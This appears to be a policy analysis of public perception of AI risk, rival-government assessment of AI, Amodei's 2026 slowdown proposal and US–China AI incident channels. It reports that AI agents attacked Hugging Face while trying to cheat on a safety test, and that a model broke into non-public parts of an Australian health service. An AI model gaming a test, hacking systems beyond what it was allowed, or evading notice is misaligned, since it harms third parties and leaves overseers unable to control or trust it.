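Finally, AI is a useful product. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, regularly uses it to prepare assignments but is deeply worried about its effect on children. Such users mostly see a patient assistant that sometimes gets things wrong. That impression is accurate, but it comes from a system with safeguards doing ordinary work, so they learn little from it about what a thousand agents without those safeguards do when they work for days on a task they cannot solve.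 Hydrogen bombs had no everyday use, so people in the 1950s had no pleasant experience of them to weigh against the photographs of Bikini.

### Knowing what AI can do and fearing it

There is a good case that AI is more visible than nuclear weapons ever were. More than a billion people use it, whereas hardly anyone has seen a nuclear explosion. In the United States, NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows how quickly people got to know it in 2025:

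| How often Americans used AI in everyday life | April 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 14% | 19% | 21% |
| Weekly | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Occasionally | 23% | 25% | 26% |
| Never | 51% | 42% | 38% |

People who use AI every day can notice when it gets better at their own work. Programmers, translators and accountants may learn more this way than from any official report. Ordinary people had no such opportunity with nuclear weapons, and governments kept most of the facts about them secret.

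Americans became worried about AI without a disaster. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In an Associated Press poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. By comparison, the American public stayed fairly calm about nuclear weapons for years after the bombing of Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people.

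But people can fear AI without knowing what it can do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that people relate to the film *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody". His own main concern was losing his job to a self-driving truck. Both fears are reasonable, but neither depends on what happened at Hugging Face. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but that another worry is more common.

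Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that half of Americans are worried about AI, including some who use it. The share who say they are angry about it rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026.

People can also hold an alarming belief and do little about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June, before the incident. In the poll, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of respondents thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two. Some of them may have meant that it was likely in the distant future, or may have seen nothing they could do about it. Others may not have thought their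 answer through.

People who know more about AI don't necessarily fear it more. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts and 5,410 other adults in 2024. Its 2025 report found that 56 per cent of the experts, but only 17 per cent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The experts presumably knew more about AI's abilities, but they had also chosen to work on it, and many earn their living from it. The surveys measured people's hopes and worries, so they can't show how far the public underestimates what AI can do. To measure that, researchers would need to ask both groups to predict how models would perform on the same tasks, and then test the models.

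An experiment could also show whether events like the July attack change what people think AI can do. Researchers could give an account of the attack to a randomly chosen half of the participants, show some of them a live demonstration as well, and ask everyone to estimate what current models can do. They should ask again a few months later, because the effect of a vivid story may fade. Polls from before and after the attack are a poor substitute, because much else happened in between.

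The difference between knowledge and fear matters for policy because someone with a general fear of AI may support any rule that sounds strict. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. That is strong support for action, but a government can't use it to decide which tests a company should have to pass or when a model is too dangerous to run. In the 1950s, people who were afraid of fallout could demand an end to the explosions that caused it. People alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face have no target that is as easy to name, because the agents began with an ordinary safety test.

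### What governments can see of a rival's AI

Governments can learn more than the public because they employ specialists and spies, but a rival's AI is still much harder to assess than its missiles. Satellites can photograph both missile bases and data centres, but a photograph doesn't show whether a data centre is training a new model, running a popular chatbot or doing research for the rival. Even a stolen copy of a model wouldn't fully show what the rival can do with it, because that depends partly on how many copies the rival runs, how long they work and whether they can cooperate.

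OpenAI's experience suggests how little a foreign government might know. The company owned the computers, had the agents' written reasoning and received an alert in June, but did not discover what was happening until 19 July. An intelligence agency would have to reach a judgement from fragments of the same information, possibly while the developer was wrong about its own model.

The British and American governments could test Kimi K3 thoroughly because Moonshot let anyone download it. They have no similar way to test any models Moonshot has not released, and the Chinese government has the same problem with OpenAI's internal models. Each side can therefore measure what its rival could do a few months ago better than what it can do now, and when progress is fast, the difference can be large.

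A government could be complacent, as the CIA was about the first Soviet bomb, or raise a false alarm, as the US Air Force did about Soviet missiles in the late 1950s. Poor evidence makes both mistakes more likely. Suppose officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival has a dangerous new capability, and then look for signs of it. The table compares good evidence, such as clear photographs of missiles, with the weaker evidence they might get about AI.

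| | Clear evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarming report if the capability exists | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of an alarming report if it does not | 1% | 20% |
| Chance that it exists, after an alarming report | 91% | 31% |
| Chance that it exists, if no such report arrives | 0.6% | 3% |

Officials with clear evidence can act on an alarming report and relax without one. If the evidence is weak, a government that treats the report as proof will be wrong about two times in three, but one that ignores it accepts almost a one-in-three chance of missing a real danger. Officials who already expect the rival to be racing will start from a probability higher than 10 per cent and find the same report much more convincing.

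Secret cyberattacks add to the uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Both governments could then expect to win a war. In a crisis, they might also have to judge large amounts of AI-generated information very quickly while others used AI to spread false reports.

The July incident also suggests that a government could mistake an AI accident for sabotage by a rival. When Hugging Face announced the attack, it did not know which model was behind it or whether the attackers were using a company's service or a downloaded model, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. If the agents had instead broken into a Chinese AI laboratory, investigators there would have found hundreds of coordinated attackers and traced some of their activity to an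 American company. They could easily have taken this for the covert sabotage that governments would expect under the doctrine of mutual sabotage. OpenAI could not have told them it was an accident until 20 July, because it did not know. Even then, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe that the agents had been trying to cheat on a test.

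## The 2026 call to slow down and the US–China talks

On 12 September 2026, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Dario Amodei, the head of the leading AI company Anthropic, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which asked the whole industry to slow down. Companies could keep training models, but he wanted them to take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had.

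Amodei gave two reasons. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become better at building its own successors, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

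Amodei thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Testing that year's models for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

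His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators much the same access as its own employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
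3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, which makes promises easier to check but does not slow anyone down. The steps that would slow AI development depend on other companies and governments.

### How much time a lead buys

Amodei also argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that these projects would then "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies". This is a defensive form of the belief in a decisive advantage, since Amodei expects that China could dominate others if it got ahead but does not propose to stop China.

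If American companies are six months ahead and China keeps working at its usual speed, the Americans could stop completely for six months, work at half speed for a year or work at two-thirds speed for eighteen months before China caught up. Each option gives them six extra months for safety work, and no other way of spreading the slowdown would gain them more time than their lead.

American companies led China in hacking ability by roughly six months in 2026, but Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Under his rule, that would require a longer American lead or a slowdown in China too. The tighter chip controls that Anthropic favoured in May could lengthen the lead and so allow a slowdown, but they would also make it harder to persuade China to join one.

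Nobody knows exactly how long the lead is. The table shows what happens if the true lead is six months and the Americans work at half speed until they think they have used it up.

| American estimate of the lead | Time at half speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months | Still 3 months ahead, having gained only 3 months for safety |
| 6 months | 12 months | Level with China |
| 9 months | 18 months | 3 months behind China |

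A cautious government would use the lowest plausible estimate and so gain even less time.

Chinese officials can also misjudge the size of the American lead. If the Americans announced a year at half speed and Chinese officials thought they were twelve months ahead, they would expect the Americans to finish the year six months ahead, and the offer would look like a small concession. If they thought the lead was only three months, they would expect to overtake the Americans halfway through the year, which would be a reason to hurry. If the lead was actually six months and Chinese laboratories then worked a quarter faster than usual, they would draw level after eight months instead of twelve.

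Using up the whole lead would also leave the Americans unable to take precautions later because, as in the 2013 race model, a country that is level with a hostile rival cannot take precautions without falling behind. Any time they spend now will not be available just before superintelligence, when mistakes would do the most harm. Amodei argues that the time should be spent now because researchers have only recently had models worth studying, and may soon have models too capable to study safely.

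### The replies

Al-Sayed (2026) notes in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the heads of other AI companies affirmed the call. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among them, although Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI because they did not want Hassabis's laboratory to build AGI first. Their agreement is some evidence that people close to the technology think it is dangerous, but a company gives up little by supporting a slowdown that begins only when everyone else joins in. AISI's December tests of GPT-6.2 Astra gave no sign that progress had slowed.

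Some people wanted to go much further. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting AI development altogether, and a House bill would require an emergency "kill switch" for AI systems. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic four days before Amodei's essay appeared. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

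The Trump administration took the opposite view. According to Al-Sayed, it scolded AI developers for "doomerism" and for proposing "globalist governance", and said that the United States had to outpace China. Trump's own statement of this view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", is incompatible with Amodei's rule. If winning decides everything, a country should use any lead to win sooner or more surely, unless it thinks its own AI might escape its control.

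Amodei had himself accepted much of the argument about China. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down with safety laws "absolutely correct". He also said that both countries would have strong reasons to keep going unless there was very strong evidence of danger. In his essay, he treats the Hugging Face incident as such evidence, but a government that wants to keep going can easily call it one company's mistake.

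Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China, and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. That would be enough for the slowdown Amodei wants. But Chinese models have stayed much closer than that, perhaps because their developers rent foreign chips and copy American models. America could therefore slow down for a few months or two years without losing its lead, depending on whether the lead is measured by model capability or computing power.

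Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about AI and education, asked what the lead would be in. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other had AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. Using a better model to produce drones also requires minerals, factories, engineers and transport. Bauschard would judge any gap by whether it is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, whether the leading country can use it on a large scale, and whether it will outlast the next model release.

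These questions matter because Amodei's rule depends on measuring the lead as a single number. A government could make the rule workable by measuring its lead in one dangerous ability, such as breaking into military networks, but it would then have to accept being behind in some others.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. This criticism is less persuasive, because Amodei described two possible outcomes, and a person can consistently fear both. He wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that even if they kept control, they could dominate democracies.

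Bauschard thinks a larger American lead would also have a drawback, because it could look to China "like a closing window" and provoke the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors expect. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that China might also act against Taiwan if its leaders thought American companies were close to AGI.

### The antitrust suit

The second step of Amodei's plan soon faced a legal challenge under competition law. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

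Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back better products, because their customers would pay more for worse ones. A company that slows down by itself bears all the losses while its competitors gain. If all of them slow down together, none loses its place, but regulators look for exactly that sort of arrangement. Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

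Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a deal, but a company's lawyers may now advise its leaders not to discuss the pace of development with competitors at all. The subscribers' complaint also raises a serious concern, because companies that jointly decide how fast AI may advance could use an arrangement meant to prevent racing to keep newcomers out and share a monopoly. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), from the US Chamber of Commerce, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law that set the same limits for every company would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything.

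### From Washington to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI safety in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a new round of talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September, Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

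Xi then visited Washington for a three-day summit. The two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, but reported that analysts valued the working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating.

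The White House named the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not mean the talks concern only AI far more capable than people. The White House said both sides had agreed to this term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its own announcement, the Chinese government called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (quoted in ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

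On 10 November Bessent said he hoped the talks would "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the US and China to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary did not list testing as a subject.

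Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control, and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). But Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump's two positions are compatible, because he could accept a channel between the two governments, which he can leave at any time, while refusing rules that would bind American companies.

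The next day Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. He added that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua reported that Xi wanted human control of AI in general, but did not report an agreement about military decisions.

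It is unclear whether officials have held a session of the dialogue since September. The two governments promised the "next exchange" for November, which suggests they counted their September talks as the first. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, they had not announced a separate date for it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither Bessent nor Xinhua described a separate session of officials. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

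Bessent said the incident channel would let either government quickly warn the other of a serious incident involving its own models. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as serious or what should happen after a warning.

### What a hotline can do

The obvious precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its messages home by telegraph. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl on the way (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). An American paper from December 1962 proposed a direct link to reduce the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communication (Miller, 2020, *Nuclear Hotlines*).

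American and Soviet leaders used the hotline during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1971 the two countries agreed to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents and planned missile launches. In 1987 they set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which work around the clock and exchange messages in standard formats, mainly about arms control treaties. Al-Sayed thinks a similar system for AI would help partly because the US and China would have to settle technical details and might then agree on larger matters.

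China and the United States already have two crisis lines, one from 1998 and a military one from 2008. The military line apparently proved useful in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese army feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." But China has also ignored such lines in a crisis, as in 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States.

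Two cases from 2026 suggest when an AI channel might be useful. In the spring, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which falsely indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship, Biddle writes, citing CNN. A call to Beijing might have cleared this up. The rule that a human must be involved would not have helped, because a person had supervised the model and other people had acted on its report.

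In June, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. Al-Sayed points out that some military networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a similar accident in a Chinese network of this kind could lead to nuclear escalation.

A call has to come early to be believed. Suppose Chinese officials trace an intrusion to an American company and think there is a 30 per cent chance that it is a deliberate attack. If Washington then says it was an accident, and nine in ten attackers would say the same, the chance of an attack falls only to 28 per cent. If Washington instead warns them before they have noticed anything, the chance falls to about 7 per cent, assuming that only one in ten attackers would send such a warning but six in ten governments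 would after a real accident.

Governments own their missiles, so they can send early warnings about them. But private companies run frontier AI, and the American government learned of some recent break-ins only when the companies reported them. OpenAI needed more than a week to notice that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A fast channel between the capitals is of little use if the American government does not yet know about an incident, so Al-Sayed argues that the channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies.

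### What a slowdown agreement would have to verify

A hotline only carries messages, and neither government has to give up anything to have one. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building warheads for more than twenty years after installing theirs. An agreement to slow AI down would require each side to check what the other was doing. The table shows four things such an agreement could limit.

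| Limit | How a rival could check it | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Release of new models | See what companies offer to the public | Keep stronger models for internal use |
| Testing before release | Exchange methods and results | Show results from a weaker model |
| Size of training runs | Count chips and inspect large data centres | Divide the training among many small sites |
| AI doing AI research | Put inspectors inside the laboratory | Disguise the research as ordinary product work |

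Limits on releases are the easiest to check but do the least to slow a race, because a company can continue its research in private. The 1963 nuclear test ban had a similar weakness because it still allowed underground tests. Limits on automated research would do the most, since Amodei fears that such research could advance faster than humans can control it, but an inspector would need to see nearly everything.

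Amodei's embedded evaluators are the best model so far for such inspections. An American evaluator inside Anthropic can keep the company's secrets, but a Chinese inspector there, or an American one inside a Chinese laboratory, might pass on methods that would help a rival catch up. Ruhl suggests that the two governments start by notifying each other of major training runs, which would be less intrusive and would at least let them know when to ask questions.

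### Why each side suspects the other of playing for time

Washington has reason to suspect that Beijing wants talks to catch up, because China is behind and any American pause narrows the gap unless Chinese laboratories pause too. Beijing can suspect that Washington wants talks to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and the day after the meeting, Bessent spoke of keeping the American lead. A freeze would preserve that lead, much as the Baruch Plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while the Soviets revealed their uranium.

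Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that AI safety talks give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). They meant this as a reason for Americans to support the talks, but Chinese officials can also read these remarks and could see the talks as spying.

Belief in a monopoly makes these suspicions much harder to overcome. Suppose a country gains 5 points by slowing down because its own AI becomes safer, but its rival might cheat and overtake it. If being overtaken would lose it 20 points, in trade and prestige over a few years, it should slow down as long as the chance of cheating is below 25 per cent. If it expects the winner to dominate it permanently, it might lose 200 points, and the chance would have to be below 2.5 per cent. Inspections that are good enough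 for two ordinary competitors may then be far too weak, even though neither country has become less honest.

The two governments could reduce this problem by moving in small steps. A country that works at half speed for a month while its rival secretly continues loses only two weeks, and it can return to full speed as soon as it becomes suspicious. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information. But small steps protect a country only if it can detect cheating within weeks, and they become less safe as AI progress speeds up, because each lost week matters more.
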